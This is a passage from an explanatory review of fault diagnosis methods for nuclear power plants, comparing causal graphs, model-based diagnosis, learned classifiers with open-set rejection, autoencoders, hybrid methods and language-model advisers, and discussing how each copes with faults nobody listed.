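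Since DUCG's large hospital trials, *Temporal Constrained Dynamic Uncertain Causality Graph* (2025) has extended it to intermittent faults, which come and go, by adding limits on when one event can cause another. The paper demonstrates the extension on an illustrative example. Independent tests of DUCG on a reactor are hard to find.

### More than one fault at a time

The Ningde program assumes that only one root fault is present, and discards any candidate that cannot explain every abnormal signal. This is efficient but risky. A single false signal could make the program discard the true fault, unless the graph includes a default cause for that signal, such as a broken sensor. If two faults occur at once, the program could discard both because neither explains every signal alone.

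Three Mile Island is an example of the second problem. The steam generators boiled dry because feedwater was lost and the emergency valves were closed, while water kept leaving the closed circuit because a relief valve had stuck. Neither explanation accounts for both signals, so a program that required one root fault for all the signals would have rejected both. The experts could avoid this by drawing the sticking of the valve as a possible consequence of the lost feedwater, since the pressure rise after the loss opened the valve, but they would have to think of that sequence first. The version tested on the invented cases handles such accidents better, because it can combine an initiating event with other failures that were already present or that followed.

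The calculation that makes two initiating events so unlikely also assumes that they are independent. A flood like the one at Fukushima Daiichi can cause many failures within minutes. A graph can include the flood as an initiating event with arrows to everything it would disable, but again only if somebody has listed it.

### Causes that nobody drew

An unlisted fault has no arrows, so the program can never diagnose it and may give a listed fault a high probability instead. In the stuck-valve example, the program makes the three probabilities add up to 100 percent even when the actual fault is unlisted.

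DUCG has a partial safeguard against causes missing from its graph. If the program has eliminated every possible cause of an abnormal reading, one of Zhang's rules attaches an unknown cause to that reading. The experts can then see that something is missing, though not what. The hospital version uses the same device to lower the probability of a disease that leaves a symptom unexplained, while the Ningde program rejects a fault that leaves a reading unexplained. The safeguard works only if at least one reading has no explanation. Most of the wrong diagnoses that the developers confirmed in hospitals were due to missing causes.

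Engineers can also put "something else" on the list from the start, but they have to invent its prior and likelihoods. If the engineers in the stuck-valve example give it a likelihood of 0.5 for each reading and a prior of 0.001, its posterior probability is 2 percent and the valve's is 90 percent. With a prior of 0.02, the same as the valve's, the figures are 24 and 69 percent. The engineers can justify the valve's numbers by how steam, water and pressure behave, but they have no similar basis for choosing numbers for a fault they have not thought of.

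## Can a model of normal operation catch a fault nobody listed?

A model of how a healthy plant behaves can reveal a fault that nobody listed, because the readings stop matching what the model predicts. The mismatch often narrows the search to a few components, but it can't show what went wrong inside them because the model describes only working equipment.

### Finding the broken part without knowing how it breaks

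Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, precisely defined this kind of diagnosis. The program starts with a description of how the components connect and what each one does when it works. Unlike MYCIN, it has no rules about how things usually fail. If the observations contradict the description, at least one component is not working as described. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction, meaning that the set needs every one of its members. A pair of components can therefore be a diagnosis even when a different component alone is another. Reiter intended the definition to cover medicine too, although the body has no design drawing to supply the description.

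*Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that reasons this way about digital circuits. In its example, three multipliers feed two adders. Both adders should give 12, but the first gives 10 while the second is correct. The first adder and the two multipliers that feed it therefore cannot all be working, and the paper calls such a set a conflict. The middle multiplier feeds both adders, so it can be at fault only if another broken part cancels its error in the second output. That leaves the first adder alone, the first multiplier alone, or the middle multiplier together with either the third multiplier or the second adder.

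Reiter proved that every diagnosis contains at least one member of every conflict, so a program can find all the diagnoses by collecting the conflicts and computing the minimal sets that include a member of each.

### A pump and two flow meters

Suppose water flows through an inlet meter, a pump and an outlet meter. In steady operation, as much water must leave as enters. The inlet meter reads 100 kilograms a second and the outlet meter 90, each accurate to about 1. Engineers call the difference between a measurement and the model's prediction a residual. Here it is 10 kilograms a second, far too large to be noise.

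The prediction relied on both meters being right and on the pipework being watertight. One of these assumptions must be false, so the possible diagnoses are a bad inlet meter, a bad outlet meter or a leak. Nobody had to describe the symptoms of a leak or the ways flow meters fail.

One more reading can distinguish a leak from a bad meter. Suppose any leak drains into a sump, where a level gauge shows how fast the water is rising. The program now has three checks.

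| Check | What it relies on | If the sump gains 10 kg/s | If the sump is steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet flow equals outlet flow | Both meters, watertight pipework | Fails | Fails |
| Inlet flow equals outlet flow plus sump gain | Both meters, sump gauge | Holds | Fails |
| Sump gains nothing | Sump gauge, watertight pipework | Fails | Holds |
| **Diagnoses** | | A leak, or a bad sump gauge together with one bad meter | One bad meter, or a leak together with a bad sump gauge |

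If each item fails independently with a probability of 1 in 1,000, any given pair of failures has a probability of 1 in a million, so single failures are far more likely. De Kleer and Williams's method needs only these failure probabilities, whereas a causal graph also needs the probability of each symptom under each fault. Their program also chooses the next measurement that should leave the least uncertainty on average. If the sump is steady, a good choice would be the pressure that the pump adds, because the pump's flow can be calculated from it. If the calculated flow is 100, a bad outlet meter is the only single failure that fits.

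A false alarm can make this logic reject the true diagnosis. If the inlet meter is bad and noise makes the steady sump appear to gain 2 kilograms a second, all three checks fail. No single failure explains this, so the program drops the true diagnosis in favour of pairs of failures. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025), from Linköping University in Sweden, calls the logic highly sensitive to false alarms and proposes using several learned models to judge how far to trust each prediction. A missed alarm does less harm, since it only leaves more candidates on the list. It becomes dangerous if the program also treats every passed check as proof that the parts involved are sound, which Jung and Krysander call the exoneration assumption.

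### PRODIAG and its blind tests

In the 1990s, Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed a diagnostic program called PRODIAG with the utility Commonwealth Edison. The program uses the direction in which measurements change instead of their exact values. *Prodiag* (1999), a paper on the theory, describes three steps. First, rules based on the conservation of mass, energy and momentum turn trends, such as rising pressure and falling flow, into an imbalance, such as a loss of mass. A dictionary then lists the types of component that could cause the imbalance. Finally, the plant's piping diagram shows which components of those types are in a position to cause it.

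Only the diagram changes from one plant to another. Argonne estimates on its web page about the software, *PRODIAG*, that this cuts the work of setting up a diagnostic system from more than 700 hours to about ten.

Reifman, Vitela and Wei (1995), in *Combined Expert System/Neural Network for Process Fault Diagnosis*, tested a diagnostic program on the training simulator of the Braidwood plant in Illinois, using the system that adds water to the reactor's closed circuit and removes it. Utility staff simulated 42 faults of 20 known types and identified them only after the developers had submitted the program's answers. In one run, the program first listed a pump, a valve, a filter and the piping between them as possible causes. A second later it had narrowed the list to the filter, which was clogged.

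The developers left out three runs, all of the same valve fault, because they suspected that the staff had set them up wrongly. They were probably right, since no reading changed in two of the three. In 37 of the remaining 39 runs, the program's list of candidates included the true fault. That is a success rate of 95 percent, or 88 percent if all 42 runs are counted. Of the 37 lists, 19 had a single candidate, 3 had two, 8 had three, and 7 had more. A recording error had also lost four of the 33 readings. The rules still worked without changes, though some diagnoses became less precise.

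The closest thing in the tests to an unlisted fault was a failed pressure sensor, because PRODIAG's rules were about equipment and barely covered instruments. The program gave a wrong diagnosis in three earlier runs, listing three healthy valves in one of them, and gave no diagnosis in the two blind runs. The three misdiagnoses count against the claim in *Prodiag* that the program is unlikely to misdiagnose unforeseen events.

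A later test used Braidwood's component cooling water system, and this time the developers did not know which faults the simulator could produce. According to the journal paper on validation, also titled *PRODIAG*, the program identified all 14 faults within 30 seconds, with varying precision. This is good evidence that it can diagnose faults for which nobody has written a specific rule. But the simulator's designers had thought of all 14. PRODIAG also assumed a single fault, readings without noise, and liquid water without steam.

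### PRO-AID on real plant data

PRODIAG's successor, PRO-AID, calculates residuals from equations. Argonne National Laboratory says users supply the piping diagram, and an electrical drawing where relevant, but no list of candidate faults. The program assembles a model from a library of pumps, valves, heat exchangers and other parts, then fits the unknown constants to the plant's data.

Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, applied the method to the feedwater heaters of a working pressurized water reactor. Two of the heaters had no feedwater flow meters, so the program calculated those flows from balances elsewhere in the system. The team call these calculated values virtual sensors. They fitted the model to startup data from between 40 and 100 percent power.

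After the startup, both heaters transferred less heat than the model predicted. Either both had deteriorated, or the meter for the total feedwater flow was wrong. The plant's operator confirmed that the heaters were behaving abnormally, but the cause remained unclear. The team thought a meter fault was less likely, because the meter would have had to drift for 17 days and then stabilise. They called the heater fault "fouling", which in the model covered any internal change that affected heat transfer, so even if the diagnosis had been certain, the plant's engineers would still have had to find out what had changed.

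The best example of catching an unusual fault comes from the Monticello boiling water reactor in Minnesota. According to Nguyen (2023), in *Digital Twins for Health Monitoring to Support Advanced Control*, the readings around one feedwater pump stopped matching the model, and PRO-AID reported a fault in that pump. People then identified the failed part as a flow straightener, a fitting that smooths the flow of water, and the utility confirmed the failure. This is a single event, and Nguyen doesn't report how many false alarms PRO-AID raised, which would matter a good deal in a program that runs all year.

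### Explaining the diagnosis in words

*Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) describes using OpenAI's GPT-4 language model to explain PRO-AID's results. In a test on a liquid-sodium loop at Argonne, operators added 10°C to the output of one temperature sensor. About a minute later, five residuals became abnormal, and only a fault in that sensor matched the pattern. A separate program gave GPT-4 the pattern and the plant information, which was meant to keep it from inventing facts. When asked why the diagnosis excluded the other faults, GPT-4 correctly answered that they would have disturbed a different set of residuals.

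Its comments on raw data were less convincing. For a healthy sensor nearby, it described readings that were rising and becoming less consistent, which would suggest a fault, but correctly concluded that the sensor was working normally. An operator might trust such an explanation too much, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

Argonne now also uses an image-reading model to convert a picture of the piping diagram into PRO-AID's input file. This saves work, but a misread connection would put an error into the plant model that PRO-AID uses for every diagnosis.

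### Goals and flows

The Danish engineer Morten Lind developed multilevel flow modelling, which describes a plant by its purpose. The model puts goals, such as keeping the core cool, at the top and represents the flows of mass and energy below them with a few standard functions: sources, sinks, stores, transports, balances and barriers. Each function depends on others lower down. For example, heat leaves a reactor's steam generators only if feedwater reaches them, which requires pumps, and the pumps require electricity.

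If heat stops leaving, a program can follow these dependencies down to the lowest function that has failed, such as the transport of feedwater, whether the cause is a pump, a valve or something unlisted. The safety functions in emergency procedures are based on similar reasoning. *Functional design approach to PWR safety* (1982), from the reactor vendor Westinghouse, used a multilevel flow model to develop procedures for restoring those functions.

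A component's function depends on the goal. In normal running, a relief valve is a barrier that keeps water in the circuit. When a crew without feedwater opens it to cool the core, the valve becomes a transport. A model built for normal running would treat the crew's correct action as a fault.

### Livingstone on Deep Space One

NASA tested similar reasoning in May 1999, when an experimental program called Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space One probe for short periods. Its diagnostic part, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft. Engineers simulated four faults: a camera whose power would not switch off, an electronics unit that stopped communicating, a sensor that misreported the state of a switch, and a thruster stuck closed. Livingstone diagnosed all four, and Remote Agent then reset the electronics unit and steered without the thruster.

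Livingstone could name such faults because its model included known failures, such as "stuck closed", as well as normal behaviour. Models of this kind can also include an "unknown" state for a component whose behaviour matches neither.

The experiment also produced an unplanned fault. A timing error in Remote Agent's own code kept the probe's engine from shutting down on schedule. Engineers on the ground noticed the problem and traced it. Livingstone could not have identified the code as the cause because its model covered only the spacecraft's hardware.

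### Too few sensors

None of these methods can detect a fault that changes no sensor reading, and having fewer sensors leaves more possible causes to consider. At the plant that Nguyen and colleagues studied, each drain pump had only one residual, so the program could detect a fault but not tell a bad pump from a bad gauge. The main feed pumps lacked so many sensors that the team could not model them. Argonne National Laboratory also ran PRO-AID on 20 simulated faults in a reactor's water-control system. With all the sensors, the program traced one fault to a single valve, but without one of the pressure gauges, it could only narrow the location to a longer section of the loop.

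A shortage of sensors may be less of a problem in the part of a plant that turns steam into electricity. EPRI's *Automatic Identification and Quantification of Simultaneous Faults through Digital Twin Fault Inference* describes a related technique as mature and already in use at several nuclear and gas plants. The technique requires adequate sensors, which EPRI says most steam-to-electricity systems have.

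### When the model is wrong

De Kleer and Williams point out that troubleshooters presume the model is correct and attribute every mismatch to a broken part. Scientists instead use mismatches to correct the model. A diagnostic program can't distinguish these two situations. A model fitted to a plant's own data can also treat a fault as normal, for example if a heater was already fouled during the startup that supplied the data.

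The worst errors come from faults that change the structure the model assumes. The model in the pump example assumes that every leak drains into the sump. If water instead escapes through a cracked tube into a neighbouring system that the model leaves out, the sump level stays steady, so the program reports a bad meter, or a leak together with a bad sump gauge. The true explanation, a leak alone, is not among its diagnoses. PRODIAG recognised leaking heat-exchanger tubes in its tests, but only because its piping diagram showed both sides of the exchanger.

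Boiling, as at Three Mile Island, also changes the structure. In a model without steam, such as PRODIAG's, a rising level in the pressurizer means the circuit is gaining water. A mass balance would have shown the level rising faster than the injection pumps alone could raise it, and the program would have triggered an alarm. But it would have looked for a bad gauge or an extra source of water, because in that model a leak cannot make the level rise.

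## What can methods that learn from data do when real faults are missing?

A program that learns from examples can identify simulated reactor accidents almost perfectly. But its accuracy often drops when a fault is smaller than those in its training data, and it may give a wrong diagnosis with near-total confidence when that data didn't include the accident. The models in the previous section avoid this by describing a healthy plant with equations. Learned programs need data, so engineers who lack data from real accidents simulate them, train on normal operation alone, or use examples from other machines.

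### Training on simulated accidents

Most of these programs are neural networks, which pass the readings through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as setting negative totals to zero. The last layer produces one score for each fault. During training, a computer compares the scores with the right answer for each example and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. If leaks lower the pressure in the training data, the weights come to reflect this without anyone programming it as a rule.

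The fault examples nearly always come from simulators, because experimental data are scarce, costly and hard to obtain, according to *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder* (2022), which concerns coolant leaks in the Chinese HPR1000 reactor. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) is a typical study. Researchers used a simulator of the CPR1000, another Chinese reactor, to model three kinds of accident, each with 20 break sizes. They used 60 percent of the data for training, 20 percent for tuning and 20 percent for testing.

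In such a test, the training and test cases come from the same simulator, so a high score mainly shows that the network has learned how that simulator behaves. A network trained on the simulator that misled the Three Mile Island operators would have learned the same mistake, and the mistake would have counted as correct in a test on the same simulator.

Accuracy can also fall when the simulator stays the same. When researchers tested one set of networks on data from the simulator of China's Fuqing plant, accuracy ranged from 99 percent down to 79 percent with severe noise and with test data unlike the training data.

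### Why a classifier always picks a fault it knows

A network usually turns its scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total so that they add up to 1. Suppose a network has learned three accidents: a loss of coolant, a ruptured steam-generator tube and a broken steam line. A fourth kind of accident occurs, and the scores are −5, −9 and −9. All three are low because none of the known accidents fits well. But *e*^(−5) makes up 96 percent of the total, so the network gives a loss of coolant a probability of 96 percent.

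Only the differences between the scores affect the result, so the program can't report that all the scores are poor. *Accident diagnosis algorithm with untrained accident identification during power-increasing operation* describes this as having no capability to answer "do not know." A causal graph with a fixed list of faults has the same problem, but engineers can read the list and see which faults are missing.

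### Rejecting unknown accidents

Kim, Chae and Koo (2024), in *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, tried to fix this with OpenMax, a method that adds an "untrained" category to a finished network. The three researchers work at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. OpenMax works as follows:

1. For each known accident, average the scores of the training cases that the network classified correctly.
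2. Measure how far each of those cases lies from its average, and fit a curve to the largest distances. The curve shows how unusual any given distance would be for that accident.
3. For a new case, measure the distance to each average. The more unusual the distance, the larger the share of that accident's score the program removes.
4. Add up the removed amounts to get a score for "untrained", then turn all the scores into probabilities.

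Suppose the scores for a new case are 8, 1 and 0. Without OpenMax, the program gives the first accident a probability of 99.9 percent. If the case lies far from all three averages and the program removes 90 percent of each score, the known accidents keep scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The 8.1 points removed go to "untrained", which then gets 99.9 percent of the probability.

The researchers used a simulator modelled on a 900-megawatt Westinghouse pressurized water reactor. They simulated 81 accidents: 30 losses of coolant, 15 tube ruptures and 36 steam-line breaks, with different sizes and locations. They cut 2,511 overlapping five-minute stretches of 19 readings from these simulations. They then left out one kind of accident, trained networks on the other two, and checked how often OpenMax put the missing accident in the "untrained" category. They repeated this with three standard activation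 functions in the networks' units (ELU, ReLU and tanh).

| Accident left out of training | Rejected, ELU | Rejected, ReLU | Rejected, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken steam line | 99% | 38% | 89% |
| Ruptured steam-generator tube | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of coolant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without OpenMax, all nine networks classified the types of accident they were trained on with 100 percent accuracy, so the ordinary test did not distinguish the network that missed most steam-line breaks from the others. The perfect scores may also be inflated, because neighbouring stretches of data share 290 of their 300 seconds. If the researchers split the stretches at random, the test set contained near copies of training cases.

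The rejection rates are the best the researchers found after trying different settings for the curve. They could choose the best setting because they had data on the missing accident, which nobody has for a truly unlisted fault. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing the setting by leaving out known accidents in turn. That is sensible, but the ReLU networks' success with two missing accidents did not carry over to the third. They rejected every tube rupture and every loss of coolant but missed most steam-line breaks.

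The researchers did not establish why the function mattered so much, but a weakness in the published formula could contribute. Negative scores lower the score of the "untrained" category. With the earlier scores of −5, −9 and −9, removing 90 percent of each would give "untrained" a score of −20.7. The program would then still name a loss of coolant, though with a probability of only 43 percent.

Other methods reject cases by distance alone. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) uses two rules for faults in bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly. A case is labeled unknown if its distance to the nearest known fault is more than 0.3 times its distance to the second nearest, or more than three times the usual spread of the nearest fault's own cases. The first rule catches cases that lie between two known faults, and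 the second catches cases that are far from all of them. The first rule rejects a case at distances of 2 and 5 from the two nearest faults, since 2/5 is 0.4. It accepts a case at distances of 10 and 40, but if the usual spread is 1, the second rule rejects that case because 10 is above the limit of 3. In the test, the network was trained on damage to each ring of a bearing separately, and the unknown fault was damage to both rings. The researchers chose the 0.3 by trying several values, so this method has the same difficulty with tuning.

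In a 2026 conference talk in Chinese, Hu Shaochun of Harbin Engineering University reported identifying unknown faults 5 to 15 percent more accurately than OpenMax and another standard method. The data included both simulated accidents and experiments on a physical test rig. In *An intelligent fault detection method for PWR-type nuclear power plants*, Arshad, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a program on ten types of fault in feedwater heaters and tested it on five other types.

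Rejection is useful only if something else can take over. Kim and colleagues want the program to hand the decision back to the operators, who since the 1980s have had procedures that don't require them to name the fault. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for forecasting, in which a fast network predicts how an accident will develop. Across 1,100 test scenarios, the network's errors tended to grow with distance from the training data, so the researchers use that distance to decide which scenarios need a slower, full simulation.

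### Learning only what is normal

A plant has plenty of data on normal operation, and a program can learn that instead. A common tool is the autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. In a pressurized water reactor with its pumps at constant speed, for example, the water warms up in the core roughly in proportion to the power, say by 32°C at full power and 16°C at half power. One number is enough to describe both the power and the temperature rise, so an autoencoder with a single unit in the middle layer can learn to reproduce every normal pair of readings.

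If the instruments show full power but a warming of only 16°C, the autoencoder cannot reproduce the pair, because every number it could store in the middle stands for a matching pair. The gap between the input and the reproduction grows, and the program raises an alarm. An ordinary limit alarm would not go off, since each reading is normal by itself.

An autoencoder can detect an unlisted fault without any examples of it, if the fault disturbs the usual relations between the readings. The method assumes that the training data cover every normal state and contain no hidden faults. If the data came only from full power, the autoencoder would flag a planned power reduction as a fault. It also only detects the fault, so a person or another program has to diagnose it. *Accident diagnosis algorithm* uses an autoencoder to check first whether an accident resembles the training data, and a second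 network to name the accident.

Principal component analysis is an older method that works on the same idea, but only with straight-line relations. It gives two alarm signals. One detects readings that keep their usual relations but are unusually far from average, and the other detects readings that break those relations. *OperAItor* (2026) tested the method on a simulated chemical plant. When a pressure sensor began to give wrong readings, the signal for broken relations reacted first, and the program confirmed a fault within a minute. The other signal rose strongly only about half an hour later, after the control system had responded to the false pressure. The readings that contributed most to each alarm also pointed to the affected equipment, where an engineer could start looking.

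Tests on real reactors have so far used real normal data but mostly artificial faults. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained on about 50,000 seconds of recordings from a working reactor, covering startups, shutdowns and various power levels. The researchers tested it on 300 seconds of normal recordings to which they had added drifts and spikes. This shows whether the autoencoder can find the kinds of disturbance they chose to add.

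It also provides little evidence about false alarms. The 50,000 seconds amount to about 14 hours. Even if the program had raised no false alarms in that time, the 3/*N* rule would put the upper bound on their rate at about one every five hours, which no control room would accept. Most plants have longer recordings, which would allow a better estimate.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles of the SAFARI-1 Research Reactor* (2026) applies autoencoders to measurements of neutron flux, or how many neutrons pass through each part of the core, at a research reactor in South Africa. The researchers mainly want to use the autoencoders' alarms to improve how staff take these measurements. This is a more modest task than diagnosing accidents, and real data exist for it.

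### Borrowing examples from elsewhere

Transfer learning starts with a network trained where faults are plentiful and adapts it to a machine where they are rare. The simplest way is to continue training the network briefly on the few examples from the new machine. If the new machine has no labelled faults, engineers can train the network to convert readings from both machines into a common form, penalizing any difference between the two converted sets.

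*On the application of transfer learning in prognostics and health management* (2020) collects examples from outside nuclear power. In one, engineers trained a network on a simulated car-body production line, then adjusted it with data from the real line. Other engineers transferred what a network had learned from experimental bearing data to locomotive bearings in service. Sharma (2021) found in *Quick Learning Mechanism with Cross-Domain Adaptation for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* that a network trained on deliberately damaged bearings could speed up the training of another network for bearings with real damage.

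The penalty can do harm when faults are rare. Suppose half the machines in the laboratory are faulty, and faulty machines have a vibration level of 5 while healthy ones have a level of 1, so the average is 3. In the field nearly every machine is healthy, so the average is close to 1. If the network matches the two averages, it shifts the values for healthy field machines up to about 3, halfway towards the faulty ones. Engineers therefore need to know roughly how common the fault is in both places before they can match the data safely.

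A diagnosis network for reactors would naturally be trained on a simulator and then used at a real plant, but there are no real accidents to test it on. *Robust AI for Accident Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants Using Meta-Learning* describes a substitute test, in which researchers trained a network on one simulator and treated the simulator of a different type of plant as the real one. The network learned a typical example of each accident and matched each new case to the closest example. Because exact readings differ between the plants, it used symptoms, which are nearly the same at both. The researchers report that it diagnosed accidents properly on the second simulator.

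This is a better test than using one simulator twice. Like PRODIAG, it relies on the fact that a leak lowers the pressure at any plant. But two simulators may share a wrong assumption about physics, and transfer can't help with a fault that is also missing from the source.

### Equipment with long records

Learning from data works best on equipment that runs constantly, fails fairly often or has many copies. For example, a program can learn to detect a drifting sensor without examples of drift, because neighbouring instruments show what the sensor should read. Hu and colleagues list trials of learned methods on thermocouples (a type of temperature sensor), control-rod drives, feedwater systems and loose parts.

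Rotating machinery also suits methods that learn from data, because a damaged bearing produces a repeating vibration and engineers can damage a cheap bearing on purpose, which they cannot do with a reactor. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and challenges in the application of soft sensing technology*, review results for pumps in nuclear plants. The weakest network they compare reached 87.2 percent accuracy and lost 12.5 percent when operating conditions varied. The strongest reached 99.5 percent and lost 2.1 percent, but needed 3,800 samples, compared with 1,500 for the weakest. These figures come from separate experiments, so the ranking is only approximate.

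Laboratory tests can also overstate how well a program diagnoses pump faults. The same review reports an average accuracy loss of 12.7 percent when laboratory data leave out the noise of a real site. It also notes a lack of long field tests and reports that the models drift by more than 5 percent a year. A program that was reliable when the plant installed it could therefore need retraining within a few years.

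### Dividing the work between knowledge and data

Hybrid methods are meant to get the general pattern from written knowledge and the fine detail from data. In 2022 engineers at Tsinghua University used a Bayesian network to identify the type of accident, then neural networks to estimate its severity. They used the safety reports of the CPR1000 reactor to link accidents to 12 readings, and tested the program on data from that reactor's simulator. Their simplified Bayesian network treats the readings as independent once the accident is known, which risks counting the same evidence twice, an error that DUCG's calculations avoid.

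The Bayesian network identified the right type in every test case, at each of four times from 0 to 50 seconds after the fault began. At ten seconds, the only errors were two large tube ruptures that a neural network classified as medium. The hybrid clearly outperformed a single neural network that classified faults into ten combinations of type and severity.

This comparison doesn't show that written knowledge caused the improvement, because splitting a ten-way choice into two easier ones might have helped just as much if neural networks had done both parts. The perfect score at zero seconds, before most readings could have changed much, also suggests that the simulated accidents were easy to tell apart.

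Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Fault Diagnosis for Key Nuclear Power Plant Systems and Equipment*. They drew a graph of causes and effects from failure analyses and operators' experience, turned it into a Bayesian network, and used simulated data to set its probabilities. They compared it with four other methods on three kinds of leak: a break in the pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor, a leak in the line that adds water to the circuit, and a leak in the tank that supplies that line. The test included minor and moderate leaks, and the minor ones were between half and two-thirds the size of the moderate ones.

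The table shows F1 scores for the minor leaks. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program catches most faults and rarely names the wrong one.

| Method | Source of its links | F1 score, minor leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Signed graph (arrows marked "raises" or "lowers") | Experts | 0.53 |
| LSTM, a neural network for time series | Simulated data | 0.62 |
| Hybrid Bayesian network | Experts, with probabilities from simulated data | 0.79 |

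At the original severity, the LSTM scored 0.97. It had apparently learned how large the changes were as well as which readings changed, so it did worse on a smaller leak. The experts' arrows do not depend on the size of the changes, which probably explains why the hybrid was steadier. Learning from data also helped the hybrid. The signed graph had the same arrows and caught nearly as many faults, but only 40 percent of its diagnoses were correct, against 83 percent for the hybrid.

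The hybrid still recognised only about half of the minor breaks in the hot pipe. So little water escaped that the pressure and radioactivity in the containment building did not rise, and those readings distinguish this break from a leak in the supply line. More training can't fix this while those readings remain unchanged.

All the data came from one plant's simulator. The hybrid's priors were also close to one-third for each of the three leaks, as if they were equally common. A real plant would need priors based on its own failure rates, and these could change the diagnosis most when the readings are ambiguous.

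### Networks shaped like the plant

Another hybrid builds the plant's layout into the neural network. In a graph neural network, each sensor is a point, and lines join sensors that engineers or the data indicate are related. The network updates each sensor's value in rounds by combining it with its neighbours' values, using learned weights. After two rounds, a sensor's value reflects readings up to two lines away. With 100 sensors, there are 9,900 ordered pairs in which the first sensor might influence the second, and the layout lets the network ignore most of them. That should help when there are few examples.

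*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning in Chemical Processes* (2026) tests such a network on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard benchmark. The test covers only fixed operating conditions.

Li and Groth (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diagnostic Reasoning for AI-Based Fault Diagnosis in Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that a physical connection does not guarantee a causal one. For example, two tanks may share a pipe with a valve that is always closed. A causal link can also exist without a physical connection, as at Fukushima Daiichi, where a flood disabled equipment that no pipe connected. A graph of known fault paths covers only the faults that engineers have thought of. Li and Groth also argue that a network can identify the right fault for the wrong reasons, and that highlighting the sensors that influenced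 its answer doesn't prove that they show the cause.

### Written knowledge and a failing machine

One of the few hybrids tested on real nuclear records predicts failures instead of diagnosing them. Mahamadou Saley, Moyaux and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry*, studied a machine that samples nuclear material. It was taking 6 samples a month instead of the intended 15, mainly because of faults. They had two years of minute-by-minute readings from 55 working cycles.

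They first trained three standard learning programs on the data alone. The best had an F1 score of 0.56 for predicting faults three hours ahead, but only 0.12 for a day ahead. Then they added the experts' rules. Among other things, these distinguished a broken sensor from planned maintenance and labeled each fault with its cause, severity and consequence. The score rose to 0.90 for three hours ahead and 0.93 for a day ahead.

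The improvement is hard to take at face value because the two programs had different tasks. The first had to predict 73 faults among 4,666 observations (1.6 percent). For the second, the team redefined a fault using the experts' rules, which gave 1,490 faults among 5,994 observations (25 percent), and common events are easier to predict. The team also list severity, consequence and priority among the variables in the final data set, although they had used the same three to define the new faults. If the program received them as inputs, they partly revealed which observations counted as faults. Oddly, the score was also higher for predictions a day ahead than for predictions three hours ahead.

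The rules may well have helped, especially in cleaning the data. A fair comparison would give both programs the new definition of a fault and only the information available before the fault occurred. The study also shows why accuracy is a poor measure for rare faults. The first program was 99.3 percent accurate, but a program that always predicted "no fault" would have been right 98.4 percent of the time.

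### Language models as builders and advisers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work directly with the written knowledge. They can help build fault models, the job that made expert systems so expensive. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) describes using a language model to help build a model of how a system's functions depend on its parts, and then to answer engineers' questions about it. The researchers tried this on a plant's auxiliary feedwater system, repeating the runs because a language model may give different answers to the same request. This use is safer than giving advice during an accident because engineers can check the model before anybody relies on it, though they will notice a wrong link more easily than a missing one.

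Language models can also analyse past events. *G-SHARE* (2026), from a team that includes Tsinghua University and the company that runs the Fuqing plant, applies one to written reports of human errors. The program follows a nine-step guideline from the Chinese nuclear industry and checks that its answers are consistent. The team found that both the steps and the checks mattered, particularly when the instructions to the model were weak.

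A more ambitious use of language models is to advise operators. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a test rig with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. An operator can type a question, such as whether it is safe to increase the power. Ordinary software calculates the total power and average temperatures from the current readings, adds them to the question and sends everything to OpenAI's GPT-4o. This removes one source of error because the language model doesn't have to do the arithmetic, much as PRO-AID made the diagnosis before GPT-4 explained it. Deciding whether it is safe to raise the power is harder, and that answer still depends on the language model.

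Other researchers ask the language model for the diagnosis itself. *OperAItor* compared three approaches, including GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, in 20 scenarios on the simulated chemical plant. All three put a true fault among their top three suggestions every time. A simple hand-written method put one first in 14 of the 20, so it was a strong competitor to the language model and much cheaper.

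*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) gives language models the evidence from a Tennessee Eastman run and descriptions of normal operation and five faults. The instructions state that this list is complete and ask for one answer from it, which makes the language model a closed-set classifier. The model could easily write "none of these" if the instructions allowed it, but researchers would have to test whether it did so at the right times.

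*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) also tests language models on the exam that American reactor operators take for their licence. Like the good scores of the candidates from Three Mile Island, a good score would show knowledge of the plant and its rules, but not how a model would handle an accident that the examiners had misunderstood.

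### What plants actually use

The published results for the accident classifiers described here, including the hybrid ones, come only from simulators and test rigs. Those for the language-model advisers come only from a test rig and a simulated chemical plant. Plants have more experience with narrower tools, such as EPRI's technique for the part of a plant that turns steam into electricity, but that technique starts from a physical model.

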